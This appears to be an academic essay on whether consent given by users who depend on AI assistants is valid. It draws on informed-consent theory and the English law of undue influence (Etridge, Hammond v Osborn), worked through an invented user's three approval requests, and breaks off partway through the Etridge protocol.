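# Dependence on AI assistants and the validity of user approval

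## What users are asked to approve, and what it means to depend on an assistant

An AI assistant is an AI system that advises a person and also acts for them, using their mail, money, files or other services. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines an advanced assistant as an artificial agent that people talk to in ordinary language, and that plans and carries out a series of actions for them in line with what they expect. Some of those actions spend the user's money or go out under the user's name, so the provider, the company that builds or runs the assistant, usually has it stop at certain points and ask for approval.

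Providers treat a user's approval as what makes an action acceptable. That seems right for a user who reads the request, knows roughly what it means and could just as easily say no. It is less obviously right for someone who has depended on the assistant for years and knows nothing about the request except what the assistant has told them.

Take Ana, an invented user who has let an assistant run her mail, calendar and bills for two years. It now asks her to approve:

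- a $40 renewal of a subscription;
- moving $18,000 of her savings into a product sold by the provider's partner;
- the provider's use of two years of her conversations to train its models and to tailor offers to her.

Suppose she says yes to all of them. What has she actually permitted?

### What an approval does

Philosophers have developed much of the theory of consent with medicine in mind. DeGrazia and Millum (2021), in *Autonomy*, describe valid consent as the waiving of a right, which makes an otherwise immoral act permissible. For example, cutting open a competent patient is assault without permission but ordinary surgery with the patient's valid consent. Approving an assistant's action works the same way. Spending $40 of Ana's money without her permission wrongs her, even if the sum is small and the subscription useful. An approval is valid if it gives permission, so that acting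 on it does not wrong the user.

The wording of a request sets the limits of the permission given. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a person consents to someone else's action *under a certain description*. If the assistant describes the savings product to Ana as an account with a better rate and she says yes, she has not consented to a product that locks up her money for five years. The assistant supplies the description, as a surgeon does in a hospital, and it may be the only one Ana has.

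The approvals also give permission to different parties. Ana lets the assistant deal with an outside company in her name when she approves the renewal or the transfer, but the data use approval gives permission to the provider, which requests it through its own product.

Arguments about approvals often run together three questions: whether the user said yes, whether the yes was valid, and whether it was wise.

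To say yes, Ana has to give a signal that she knows counts as consent. Almost anything can serve as the signal. DeGrazia and Millum mention a word, a gesture, a signature, and even silence after the chair of a meeting asks for objections. A patient who signs a consent form believing it is a petition has not consented, and neither has a user who taps "approve" while trying to clear a notification.

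Valid consent requires more than saying yes. DeGrazia and Millum list five elements: the capacity to decide, disclosure of the relevant facts, understanding, voluntariness, and authorization, which is the signal of consent itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines valid consent as consent that is sufficiently capacitated, informed and voluntary. Both lists leave a lot open, especially how much a person has to understand, and this accounts for a good part of the disagreement over dependent users.

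Whether an approval is wise is separate from whether it is valid, because people have a right to make poor choices about their own affairs. Ana can validly approve renewing a subscription she hasn't opened since spring, even though it wastes $40. Conversely, if the assistant lied to her about the savings product's fees, her approval would be invalid even if the product turned out to be the best possible place for her $18,000. DeGrazia and Millum add that a doctor's obligation to help a patient choose well is much weaker than the obligation to obtain valid consent. Neither a critic who points to Ana's losses nor the provider who points to a log entry has shown whether she really agreed.

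The doubts that dependence raises mostly concern what users accept, because a refusal has fewer conditions to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a patient's "no" to an intervention in their body often stands even when they lack the information or the capacity for an autonomous "yes". Something similar probably holds for money and data. If Ana turns down the data use for muddled reasons, the provider still has no permission.

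This discussion is about moral validity, which can differ from legal validity in both directions. A court might hold Ana to terms she scrolled past, although it is doubtful that she gave any real permission. In many places, a spoken promise to sell a house is not legally binding, even if the owner made it freely and knowingly. Law also uses consent for narrower purposes. For example, a patient can use the lack of informed consent to establish negligence or battery. Still, each subject is very useful for understanding the other, since judges were deciding whether trusting clients had really agreed to their advisers' proposals long before AI assistants existed.

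### What people hand over, and the four forms of request

Two personal agents released to the public in September 2026 give a fair picture of what users now delegate. One is OpenAI's Dots. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited them to its Pro subscribers, extended them to the cheaper Plus plan on December 2, and now lets them sign in to websites through a password manager. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes assistants that take on "ongoing responsibilities". For example, a Dot might notice that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, check the shop's price-match policy, and start a refund request once the user approves.

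The other is Meta's Muse. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026) describes how it reads mail, books travel, fills in forms, negotiates, and pays with the user's card. *Meta launches Muse AI assistant* (Albergotti, 2026) adds that it can connect to and control calendars and health information. *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (ABC News, 2026) gathers examples from users. One said that Muse had found and cancelled forgotten subscriptions, and another said that it had negotiated a lower internet bill. These examples come from social media posts by people who were pleased enough to post, so they show the range of tasks but not how often Muse succeeds.

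Requests for approval come in four forms. The simplest is a prompt for one action, and OpenAI's payment feature, ChatGPT Wallet, is a careful example. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*). The payment network then issues a substitute card number, so that neither the shop nor the agent sees the real one, and the system records what the user allowed. This protects well against a thief who has the user's phone, and it provides very good evidence that the user said yes. It is much weaker evidence that the approval was valid, because a fingerprint looks the same whether or not the user thought about the purchase.

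A user can also approve a plan, so that one yes covers many steps. The user gives Muse a goal, and Muse helps develop a plan. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Meta as saying that Muse then "advances the work on its own". *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (Schenck, 2026) describes the system as getting on with the job "once authorized". Ana's savings transfer could easily be a plan to open an account with the partner, close the old one and move the money. But some steps in a plan only become definite after the user has agreed to it. OpenAI is adding a view in which users can monitor, stop or redirect what their Dots are doing, which gives them a second chance to object if they look.

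With a standing permission, the user sets a rule in advance that allows, refuses or refers back a whole class of actions. Current products are moving towards such permissions. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, gives the example of a "standing assignment" to watch an internet bill for price rises, which only gives the assistant permission to look. But according to Constantin, OpenAI expects users eventually to hand over purchases entirely, within limits on spending, category or period. If Ana had a rule allowing any renewal under $50, she would never see the $40 request, and the approval to examine would be the one she gave to the rule, perhaps a year earlier.

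Muse already does some sorting of this kind. A separate system called Sentinel sits between Muse and the internet. It distinguishes permission to read from permission to write, lets low-risk tasks through, and asks the user before anything consequential. If the user leaves it to the system to decide what counts as consequential, the system also decides which actions the user has a say in.

Unlike the other forms of approval, consent to a data use often gives the user no particular action to look at. Meta says that it keeps Muse conversations away from its advertising systems and that users can opt out of having their interactions train its models. Constantin points out that the advertising promise is for now a policy that the system doesn't enforce, since Meta hasn't yet shipped the version that would stop it from seeing inside a user's workspace. An opt-out also treats silence as consent.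 This works in a meeting because everyone present heard the question, but it's not clear that every user of an app has heard it.

Requests can also cover data that users have already shared. DeGrazia and Millum discuss a researcher who collected blood samples with consent to diabetes research and, ten years later, wants to use them to study heart disease and mood disorders. They first ask whether the original consent, as participants could reasonably be expected to understand it, covered the new use. Ana wrote two years of messages to get her mail answered and her bills paid. Her provider, which is more openly commercial than Meta says it is with Muse, now wants to use them for training and tailored offers. It needs new permission for these purposes, and Ana may not remember most of what she wrote.

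### Three kinds of dependence

Reliance means using the assistant's advice or work instead of one's own. Dependence is reliance that the user can no longer easily give up. Gabriel and colleagues warned in 2024 against relationships with assistants that rest on "unwarranted emotional entanglement or material dependence". They attributed the risk to the number of tasks people might outsource and to the systems' human-like character and conversational fluency. They were anticipating the risks of a technology still taking shape, so they identified a danger but did not measure it. When judging approvals, it also helps to consider a third kind of dependence, on the assistant as a source of information.

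Practical dependence consists of lost skills and the difficulty of leaving. After two years Ana may not remember which account pays the electricity bill, and moving to another service might take her several weekends. She can still refuse a $40 renewal, but her dependence starts to matter when a refusal puts the whole service at risk. If the provider made the data use a condition of keeping the assistant, Ana would be weighing her privacy against the running of her household. DeGrazia and Millum discuss a similar but far harsher case, in which a patient with kidney disease will accept almost any terms from whoever offers to pay for treatment. They think such an offer leaves the patient subject to another's will, though they don't call it coercion.

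A user is informationally dependent when most of what they know about a request comes from the assistant. Ana first heard of the savings product from her assistant, which also summarized the bank's letters, reported her balance and described the risks. She might be able to manage her own money and feel free to refuse, yet have nothing to check the proposal against. This kind of dependence can exist on the first day, for any request on a subject the user knows little about.

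Emotional dependence is attachment that makes refusing or leaving painful. Gabriel and colleagues expected people to use assistants as counsellors and companions, and someone who confides in an assistant every evening may find it hard to turn down its suggestions. In a parallel case from DeGrazia and Millum, a patient asks to transfer to another doctor, the current doctor sighs and says how bad this makes her feel, and the patient backs down. They call this motivational manipulation. It involves no threat or lie, and they consider it wrong, but not enough to make consent invalid. Theorists who think valid consent requires freedom from this sort of pressure will disagree.

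Frequent use alone does not make someone dependent on an assistant. Suppose two people have assistants that pay the same forty bills a month. One is a retired bookkeeper who reviews the statements every quarter and could take the work back in an afternoon. The other no longer knows which bank holds the mortgage. Their usage records would be identical, but only the second would have trouble if the assistant disappeared or if they wanted to check something it had told them. Conversely, someone who consults an assistant once a year about taxes and cannot judge the answer is dependent on it. Dependence is not always bad, though. DeGrazia and Millum remark that someone too intent on staying independent of other people's influence may miss out on relationships that require some reliance.

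Dependence also comes in degrees. DeGrazia and Millum hold that consent is either valid or invalid, while control over a person can be stronger or weaker, so deciding how much control makes consent invalid is a matter of judgement. They also give reasons for thinking that the capacity to decide varies with the decision. Ana is a competent adult, and two years with an assistant haven't changed that. She probably knows exactly what a $40 renewal is, but she may understand the savings product much less well, and what a company could infer from two years of her conversations even less. A good account of valid approval should allow her approval to be valid for one of these decisions and invalid for another, even on the same day.

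### Four views of when an approval is valid

On one view, an approval is valid only if the user understands the request and judges it independently, a standard that bioethicists call autonomous authorization. A second view, from the law of undue influence, treats an approval as suspect when it benefits the party the user trusts or depends on, and requires that party to show that the user decided freely. On a third view, people can validly approve something because they trust the adviser who recommends it, without weighing the information themselves. A fourth view draws on the law of fiduciaries, who are legally bound to act loyally for the people who rely on them. It would put less weight on approval and give the provider duties that apply whatever the user has agreed to.

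## The view that approval requires understanding and independent judgement

Bioethicists developed this view to explain why doctors need a patient's permission even when the doctors know better. Since the 1970s their main answer has been the patient's autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who compare an autonomous person to an independent government that manages its own territory and sets its own policies. On this view, Ana's yes has moral force because she is exercising authority over her own money and data, so it lacks that force if someone else was in effect making the decision.

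### Autonomous authorization

The classic statement of the view is Faden and Beauchamp's *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), which sets three conditions for an autonomous action: intention, understanding and the absence of controlling influence. Beauchamp and Faden's encyclopedia article *Informed Consent: Meaning and Elements* (1995) applies these conditions to consent. It defines informed consent as an autonomous authorization, in which a person intentionally authorizes someone to do something, with substantial understanding and substantial freedom from other people's control.

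Their list of its elements adds a recommendation and a decision to DeGrazia and Millum's five. Beauchamp (2017) defends the same list in *The Idea of a “Standard View” of Informed Consent*. Because the list includes a recommendation, the view doesn't rule out advice as such. Ana's assistant can tell her what it thinks she should do, and her approval can still be her own.

Beauchamp and Faden require only substantial understanding, rejecting "full disclosure and complete understanding" as a standard that nobody could meet. People need to understand only the material facts, which are the ones a reasonable person would need to choose among the alternatives. Jacobs (2023), in *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*, contrasts the gauge of a needle, which is not material to a patient's decision, with a risk of infertility, which clearly is. For Ana's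 savings transfer, the material facts would include the fees, the five-year lock-up and the provider's partnership with the seller.

Independent judgement is harder to find among Faden and Beauchamp's three conditions. They discuss whether an autonomous action must also be authentic, meaning that the person has reflected on their motives and accepted them, but they don't add this as a condition. Someone who thinks Ana's approvals are too unreflective therefore has to show either that the assistant controlled her or that she never authorized anything. The second option is more promising than it sounds, because Faden and Beauchamp distinguish authorizing a proposal from merely acquiescing in it, yielding to it or complying with it. If Ana says yes only because she always says yes to the assistant, she has arguably complied without authorizing anything.

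A signature can't settle whether someone understood what they approved and judged it independently. Beauchamp and Faden point out that "informed consent" also has an institutional meaning, which is approval that satisfies the rules of a hospital or regulator, whatever those rules are. A bright sixteen-year-old may autonomously authorize an operation that the rules don't let her consent to, and an adult may sign every page of a consent form without understanding any of it.

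Institutions easily overlook the difference. In a 1982 survey that asked American doctors what informed consent meant, only 26 percent mentioned the patient giving permission or agreeing to treatment. Most seemed to think it meant the doctor giving the patient information. A provider that relies on a fingerprint to show that a user's approval is valid is making a similar mistake. Beauchamp and Faden want rules to be judged against the standard of autonomous authorization, though they accept that rules must also be fair and efficient.

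### Three ways dependence could defeat an approval

A dependent user could fall short of this standard because they don't understand the request, don't judge it independently, or rely on the assistant too much to refuse. Each of these problems has a close parallel in medicine.

Patients who join clinical trials often assume that the trial, like ordinary care, is meant to help them personally, when its purpose is to produce general knowledge. Researchers call this the therapeutic misconception. Millum and Bromwich (2021), in *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?*, cite a survey of American cancer patients in trials in which 29% wrongly agreed that research had already shown their treatment to be the best for their type of cancer, and another 40% were unsure. Sixty-four percent failed to recognize that joining a trial carried risks beyond those of standard treatment.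 Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021), in *The reality of informed consent*, reviewed the research on patients' comprehension more broadly and reported that patients have a limited understanding of the basic components of consent.

The setting probably explains part of this, since patients are used to doctors who are trying to make them better. Ana is similarly used to an assistant that sorts her mail and pays her bills, so when it proposes the savings product, she will naturally take this as more of the same help. She might be able to recite the interest rate and still misunderstand what kind of request it is. But Bromwich (2014), in *Understanding, interests and informed consent*, notes that people who believe an activity is for their benefit are under no misconception if it really is. So the worry applies to the transfer and the data use, but hardly to an ordinary renewal.

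The nearest medical case to the problem of independence is a doctor who asks one of her own patients to join a study she is running. The patient worries that his care will suffer if he declines, although the doctor has said nothing of the kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the norm has been to treat his consent as invalid if the fear is well founded or if the doctor deliberately caused it. Many people go further and think his uncertainty alone makes his consent invalid, given how much power doctors have over their patients.

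Ana may likewise worry that the assistant will serve her less well if she refuses the data use. Her worry is well founded if refusing switches off features she relies on. If it doesn't, the provider has little excuse for not telling her so on the same screen.

But this case doesn't quite capture what people fear about long-term users. The worried patient may have judged the study well and concluded that it's a bad idea, but he doesn't dare act on his judgement. A user who has lost the habit of judging has no such fear and approves because the last two hundred suggestions were fine.

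Some users have no decent alternative to agreeing. Philosophers call these "no choice" situations, and the standard example is a poor man who can get a life-saving drug only by joining a risky trial that supplies it for free. Nobody is threatening him, but none of his options is decent, and some philosophers conclude that his consent is involuntary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a forceful counterexample. A rich woman whose only alternative to death is a drug with horrible side effects has no decent options either, yet it would be absurd to forbid her doctor to give it to her. Adding that the poor man's situation results from injustice doesn't help the argument much. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, American military doctors could permissibly perform life-saving amputations on people who consented, whether or not injustice had contributed to their injuries.

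A lack of alternatives doesn't invalidate consent by itself. The bioethicists Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer suggest that it does only when the offer unfairly removes options. A robber's threat of "your money or your life" does this, but offering someone a drug doesn't, because it gives them an additional option.

Under this test, it matters when an assistant's provider makes a request. A new customer who is offered an assistant in exchange for their data gains an option. If Ana has used the assistant for two years and is then told she must agree to the data use or lose the service, she has fewer options than she had before the change. The provider might reply that it never promised to keep the old terms. Whether the change is unfair then depends on what it did promise, and perhaps on how strongly it encouraged her to let the assistant manage her affairs.

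Other philosophers think that "no choice" situations weaken voluntariness without destroying it. If researchers gave the poor man the drug whether or not he joined the trial, his decision would seem freer. The equivalent for Ana would be letting her keep her assistant whatever she decides about her data.

### Extending the view to AI

Recent papers on AI have concentrated on users who face no threat and have plenty of alternatives but have let the system take over their decisions. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this happens. One is "stealth influence", in which a system steers a decision through framing, ordering and gentle repetition, for example by presenting one option as the caring one. The other is "substitution", in which a person, over long use, stops working out their own reasons, tolerating indecision and consulting people who might disagree.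 Each act of delegation is small, but together they transfer the decisions to the system.

A user who has gradually outsourced her judgement may be entirely happy with the arrangement and say so if asked. From outside, her approval looks the same as approval based on independent judgement. Xu and colleagues conclude that surface consent is not evidence of autonomy, and that disclosure alone can't solve the problem. They would look at how the user reached the decision: whether alternatives were really available, whether the reasons were her own, and whether she could have disagreed.

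Proponents of this view seem to be right that approval is poor evidence of judgement, at least when it comes from users who approve nearly everything. A yes is evidence that someone judged a request only if people who judge requests say yes more often than people who don't. Suppose that users who think about requests approve 85 out of 100, and users who have stopped thinking approve 99. Each yes is then slight evidence that the user wasn't thinking. This doesn't show that the approval is invalid, because a careful bookkeeper with forty correct bills would also approve all forty.

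Xu and colleagues offer a conceptual framework but do not measure how often substitution happens, and they write mainly about systems that people treat as companions or confidants. They also go too far in requiring that a system never treat agreement as authorization when a user's autonomy is at risk. Taken literally, this would leave a dependent user unable to permit anything, even a $40 renewal, which would restrict the autonomy the rule is meant to protect. A more workable rule would accept agreement only with some sign of how the user arrived at it.

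Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) argue in *Knowledge Isn't Power* that even well-informed people may not decide freely when they deal with social robots, which use human-like language and behaviour. In one experiment they cite, participants doing menial tasks knew they could quit at any time. When they tried to, a robot prodded them to continue, and almost half obeyed. Some of those who obeyed said they did so because the robot couldn't respond to anything new. Berzuk and colleagues think social robots combine two sources of influence. People tend to trust automated output over human judgement (automation bias), and they also feel obliged to a robot as they would to a companion.

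If this is right, telling Ana more about her assistant might improve her understanding but do little for her independence. However, the experiment used a robot in the same room, and Berzuk and colleagues argue that physical presence produces stronger reactions than a character on a screen. Ana's assistant has no body, but she has had two years to come to trust it, whereas participants had a single session with the robot. The experiment could therefore overstate or understate the pressure on her.

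*Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) adds that the problem may start with a valid approval. It describes an "autonomy trap", in which a person's initial authorization makes it possible for their later choices to erode gradually. Ana may have known exactly what she was doing when she connected her bank account, but then become less and less able to reconsider that decision.

Other applications of the standard to AI are closer to ordinary disclosure. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), on diagnostic agents in sub-Saharan Africa, proposes telling patients in plain language that a computer system analysed their data, how it reaches decisions, and that they can ask for a human to review the result. It recommends a spoken notice from a health worker over a long technical form. This would help patients understand, but it assumes they are ready to use the information.

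### Does the standard invalidate too much?

The main objection to the view is that hardly anyone meets its standard, whether or not they depend on an assistant. The retired bookkeeper who could go back to handling all her own bills in an afternoon has probably never read her assistant's terms of service. Millum and Bromwich note that most people sign such terms or click "Agree" without a second glance. If those approvals are invalid because of what people don't understand, dependence has little effect on whether an approval is valid.

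Millum and Bromwich also doubt that bioethicists believe their own standard. Experimenting on competent adults without valid consent is supposed to be an egregious wrong, and surveys have shown for decades that many participants don't understand their trials. These findings should have caused an outcry and halted research until someone fixed the problem, but they did neither. Millum and Bromwich also describe a study in which a panel of experts agreed on what people must understand before donating to a biobank. The panel then learned that a third of potential participants didn't understand all of it, even after reviewing the information and retaking the test. On several items, more than 30% of the experts were unwilling to exclude the people who had failed.

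In *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?* (2007), the philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan argues that the standard view mistakes an ethical aspiration for a minimum standard and makes investigators wholly responsible for participants' comprehension. It would also require ending many perfectly ethical studies. In *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011), Miller and Wertheimer add that the view is unfair to the person asking for consent. Investigators need to know when they can rely on someone's consent, and they can't know this if its validity depends on what is going on in that person's head.

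Defenders can answer part of this by letting the standard vary with the decision. Jacobs observes that a customer who orders champagne in a club validly consents to pay for it even if nobody mentions the price, and that consent in medicine must meet a much higher standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, robust consent matters more when an intervention is riskier, affects someone's life more, or is more controversial, and when the practitioner has greater conflicts of interest and less supervision. Under a varying standard, most of the small approvals that users give every day would still be valid.

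It wouldn't make clicking "Agree" on a long data policy valid approval, since the impact may be large and the provider has an interest in the answer. Defenders should probably accept that conclusion, because it isn't very surprising that people who scroll past forty pages of terms haven't given permission for everything in them. The conclusion is much harder to accept in the case of thousands of cancer patients who wanted to be in their trials.

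Providers also cannot meet the standard by asking for approval more often. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) rejects explicit consent for every decision as naïve, because cookie banners have led users to accept out of habit rather than give informed consent.

### A fair chance to understand

Critics of autonomous authorization propose that a real opportunity to understand is enough for valid consent. Bromwich explains that Sreenivasan separates the duty to disclose information from the duty to obtain voluntary consent, which the standard view combines. We disclose information in the hope that people will understand it, but failing to understand it doesn't necessarily make their consent invalid. Sreenivasan restricts his claim to trials in which the benefit to the participant is enough by itself to justify the risks. He argues that the clinical interests of participants in these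 trials are protected even if they misjudge the risks and benefits.

Bromwich replies that almost no trials fit this description. Even a comparison of two accepted treatments usually involves extra blood draws, scans or biopsies that don't benefit the patient. The few trials that do fit are directed at the participants' good, so the therapeutic misconception can't arise in them. Her objection also applies to assistants. Ana's ignorance would matter less if a transfer were certain to be good for her, but the provider's stake in the sale is a reason to doubt that it would be.

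Millum and Bromwich offer a version that doesn't depend on the decision being good for the person. They think disclosure and understanding serve different purposes, and they compare two cases to show this. In both, a researcher tells a participant that a drug has risks A and B and that there may be unknown risks. In the first case she knows of no other risks, and in the second she knows about risk C but doesn't mention it. The participant understands the same things in both cases, yet his consent seems valid in the first and invalid in the second. They argue that the second consent is invalid because the researcher controls his decision by withholding information.

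On their account, the person asking must disclose what they know if they have reason to think it is relevant and judge that the other person would reasonably expect to hear it. But the person consenting needs to understand only that they are being asked for consent, how to give or refuse it, and what they are consenting to. They don't have to understand the risks or the purpose, just as you can lend someone your car for an hour without knowing why they want it.

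This demands more of providers than it may seem to. Millum and Bromwich say that a researcher who keeps using methods of explanation she knows are ineffective, when better ones are available, risks exercising the kind of control that invalidates consent. A provider can measure how long users spend on each approval screen. If almost nobody opens the page that mentions the lock-up period, the provider can hardly claim that putting the information there gave Ana a fair chance to learn about it.

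Critics object that giving people an opportunity to understand isn't enough when the person seeking their consent can see that they still don't. In *Two Models of Informed Consent*, Jansen (2022) imagines a participant who had every chance to learn about a trial but doesn't want to know, and a researcher who knows this. If the researcher shouldn't enrol her, the autonomous-authorization account can explain why, but the fair-opportunity account has difficulty doing so. Gutmann Koch (2024) argues that the law should go further and require doctors to ensure that patients understand the risks, benefits and alternatives.

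Millum and Bromwich describe a similar case. Billy barely skims the consent form, asks no questions and stares out of the window while a doctor explains an experimental brain implant. They agree that it may be wrong to enrol him. But they think his consent can be valid if the disclosure was adequate and he knows that surgeons will open his skull and implant something. In their view, the wrong lies in neglecting a separate duty to help people decide well, which becomes stricter as the stakes rise.

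In practice, both sides would tell the doctor to stop and check what Billy has understood. If the doctor doesn't, one side would say Billy has a complaint about poor care, and the other would say the surgeons have operated on him without permission.

Dependence also complicates the idea of a fair chance. Ana's assistant has read two years of her messages, so her provider may be much better placed than a researcher to notice that she hasn't understood something, and checking would take little effort. This weakens Miller and Wertheimer's complaint about fair notice. And if everything Ana knows about the savings product comes from the assistant, her opportunity to understand it is only as good as the assistant's account. A link to the full terms gives the bookkeeper a real opportunity to understand them, but it may not give one to someone who no longer knows how to read a bank statement. A user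 might know all this and choose to trust the assistant anyway, which raises separate questions about trust-based consent.

### Ana's three requests

On this view, Ana's approval of the $40 renewal is valid. She knows what the subscription is and what it costs, she can refuse without losing anything else, and the stakes are too low to require much reflection. Her approval would be invalid only if she had tapped "approve" by accident.

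Ana's approval of the $18,000 transfer is probably invalid. If she thinks she is moving her savings to an ordinary account with a better rate, she lacks a material fact, and Millum and Bromwich would agree that her approval is invalid because the provider withheld information about the lock-up. If the assistant had instead explained the lock-up, the fees and the partnership clearly, and Ana had skimmed the explanation and said yes because its suggestions usually work out, a fair-opportunity theorist could accept her approval but add that the provider should have checked with her before moving so much money. A defender of autonomous authorization would not accept it until Ana could say roughly what she was giving up and why she wanted to.

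The data use is the least likely to have valid approval. Ana would have to realize that this request serves the provider, and have some idea of what the provider could infer from two years of her conversations and how it might use this to sell her things. Few people could do that, whether or not they depend on an assistant. If refusing would mean losing the assistant, there is also serious doubt that her yes was voluntary, and if the provider treats her silence as agreement, she hasn't intentionally authorized anything. To get valid approval, the provider would have to explain the use in terms she can follow, let her keep the assistant either way, and wait for her to say yes.

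## The view that approval is suspect when the trusted party benefits

A provider usually can't tell how carefully a user thought before tapping "approve", but it knows whether it benefits from the approval and roughly how much the user relies on it. English judges have decided cases on facts like these for more than two hundred years. Under the law of undue influence, they can set aside a gift or contract obtained by abusing another person's trust or dependence. In *Huguenin v Baseley* (1807), Lord Eldon was willing to assume that a woman had meant to give her property away, but he thought the court still had to ask "how the intention was produced".

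On this view, a dependent user's approval is suspect when the assistant's provider benefits from it, but that does not make it invalid. The provider can still rely on the approval by showing that the user decided freely.

This test differs from a test of understanding. In 1852 Lord Romilly held that anyone who receives a large gift must prove that the giver fully understood it, which is close to what autonomous authorization would require. *Undue Influence* (Hill, 2025), a barrister's review of the English cases, quotes a later judge who calls this rule "the Romilly heresy" and bad law. Judges generally hold adults to bargains they only half understood, unless something was wrong with how they came to agree.

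### How trust creates a presumption

Someone can prove undue influence directly, by showing what the other party did to get their agreement. If Ana's chat history showed that the assistant had brought up the savings product every evening for a month and told her that responsible people had already switched, she would have the beginnings of a case of actual undue influence. She might still lose, because contract law tolerates a lot of salesmanship. Tjong Tjin Tai remarks in *Contract Law and Persuasive Design* that there is hardly any theory of why the law allows such influence or where its limits lie. This makes it hard to say when an interface or an AI system has gone too far.

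Direct proof of undue influence is often unavailable. The conversations may have been private, and someone who is trusted completely does not need to apply pressure. Courts may therefore infer undue influence when one person in a relationship has influence over the other and a transaction calls for explanation. The leading authority is the House of Lords' decision in *Royal Bank of Scotland Plc v Etridge (No 2)* (2001).

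Courts presume influence in some relationships, including those between solicitor and client, doctor and patient, and parent and young child. In other relationships, a person has to prove that they trusted the other party with their affairs or had come under that party's control. A bank's customer usually can't prove this. Courts don't presume influence between spouses either, but a wife can establish her husband's influence just by showing that she leaves every financial decision to him and does what he suggests.

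Trust is common and mostly harmless, so it doesn't by itself raise a presumption of undue influence. Lord Nicholls, who gave the main judgment in Etridge, said that the law would deserve ridicule if it applied the presumption to every birthday present from a child to a parent, or every client's agreement to pay a solicitor's reasonable fees. The presumption arises only when the ordinary motives of people in that relationship don't readily explain the transaction. A transaction that is worse for the weaker party needs a stronger explanation.

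Once both facts are established, the party who benefited must produce evidence that the other person used free and independent judgement. The usual evidence is that a competent outsider, typically a lawyer, explained the transaction beforehand. Hill quotes the Privy Council's ruling in *Nature Resorts v First Citizens Bank* (2022) that such advice is neither necessary nor conclusive. If the evidence is insufficient, the weaker party may choose whether to cancel the transaction, so Ana could keep a savings product that had turned out well.

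### Two generous people

In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), Miss Allcard had joined a religious sisterhood, taken vows of poverty and obedience, and given it her property. Its rules barred sisters from seeking outside advice without the superior's permission. Lord Justice Lindley found that nobody had put any pressure on her beyond what came with the vows and the training. He attributed her gifts to her own "enthusiastic devotion", but thought they were still open to challenge because no independent person had told her that her vows had no legal force or that she couldn't get the property back if she left. She still lost, because she waited about six years after leaving to sue.

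Her position was quite like that of a long-term user. The influence came from an arrangement she had willingly entered, and it affected her without anyone having to exploit it on a particular day.

Dennis Pritler's case is closer to everyday life. He was a retired teacher in his seventies who lived alone, and a neighbour, Susan Osborn, had begun to shop and cook for him. In 1999 he gave her £297,005, nearly 91.6% of his liquid assets. The trial judge believed Mrs Osborn's account that he had raised the idea himself several times over the previous year, and let the gift stand.

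The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in *Hammond v Osborn* (2002). Mrs Osborn had asked Pritler whether he was sure, but she had never told him the total or how little he would have left. Cashing in the investments had exposed him to a tax bill of almost £50,000, when he had about £27,000 in cash. Her son, a former bank branch manager, had helped with the paperwork and told the court he was acting for his mother. Nobody had advised Pritler. Lord Justice Ward adopted a textbook's summary that "the problem is not lack of understanding but lack of independence."

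That sentence slightly oversimplifies the case, because Pritler lacked both. Sir Martin Nourse's leading judgment relies heavily on what Pritler hadn't been told. So Hammond is strong authority that a willing, unpressured gift can fail, but weaker authority that a fully informed one can. Lord Nicholls gives better support for the second point in Etridge, where he said that a person may understand a large gift completely and still be acting under someone's influence.

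### California's factors

California has a statutory test with no automatic shift in the burden of proof. Its Welfare and Institutions Code, in the part on abuse of elders and dependent adults, defines undue influence as excessive persuasion that overcomes a person's free will and results in inequity. A court must consider the victim's vulnerability, the influencer's apparent authority, the tactics used, and the fairness of the result, though an unfair result isn't enough by itself to prove undue influence. Under the code, vulnerability can include isolation and dependency, and tactics can include controlling access to information, using affection, and acting in haste or secrecy.

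These factors describe an assistant surprisingly well. Ana's assistant controls much of what she knows about her money, speaks with the authority of an expert, and may be affectionate. But Ana would have to show that the persuasion was excessive, which dependent people often can't do. The English presumption helps her more if the assistant mentioned the savings product once, mildly, and she said yes because she always does.

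Vulnerability is also a contested factor. Boyle (2024), in *Undoing Undue Influence*, would drop it from the doctrine because it has let judges' subjective impressions into decisions about contracts. Boyle's proposal has some merit for users of assistants, since many competent adults would resent having to present themselves as vulnerable. But a test that excluded the user's circumstances would treat Ana and the retired bookkeeper alike. Under the English test, courts mostly avoid the problem by asking whether the person relied on the other party, which is easier to establish than whether they were weak.

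### When a bank has to check

Often one person exerts the influence and another ends up with the contract. For example, a husband may persuade his wife to mortgage their home for his business debts, though the bank that lends the money has done nothing to influence her. English law lets the wife cancel the mortgage if the husband was acting as the bank's agent or if the bank had notice of his conduct. A bank can have notice in this legal sense, and so lose its rights, without knowing anything about the marriage.

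The modern rules began with *Barclays Bank v O'Brien* (1993). Mr O'Brien told his wife that a charge on their house was limited to £60,000 and would last three weeks, but it was unlimited. She signed without reading it, and the bank's staff explained nothing. The House of Lords held that the bank could enforce the charge against her only up to £60,000.

Etridge brought together eight appeals arising from similar transactions, seven of them between a wife and a bank. Four of the seven wives succeeded, though Mrs Etridge herself didn't. The House of Lords ruled that a bank is "put on inquiry" whenever a wife offers to guarantee her husband's debts, and extended this to every guarantee in which the relationship between guarantor and debtor isn't commercial. The bank must then follow a series of steps known as the Etridge protocol:

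- It writes to the wife directly and says that it needs written confirmation from a solicitor acting for her, so that she can't later dispute that the transaction binds her.
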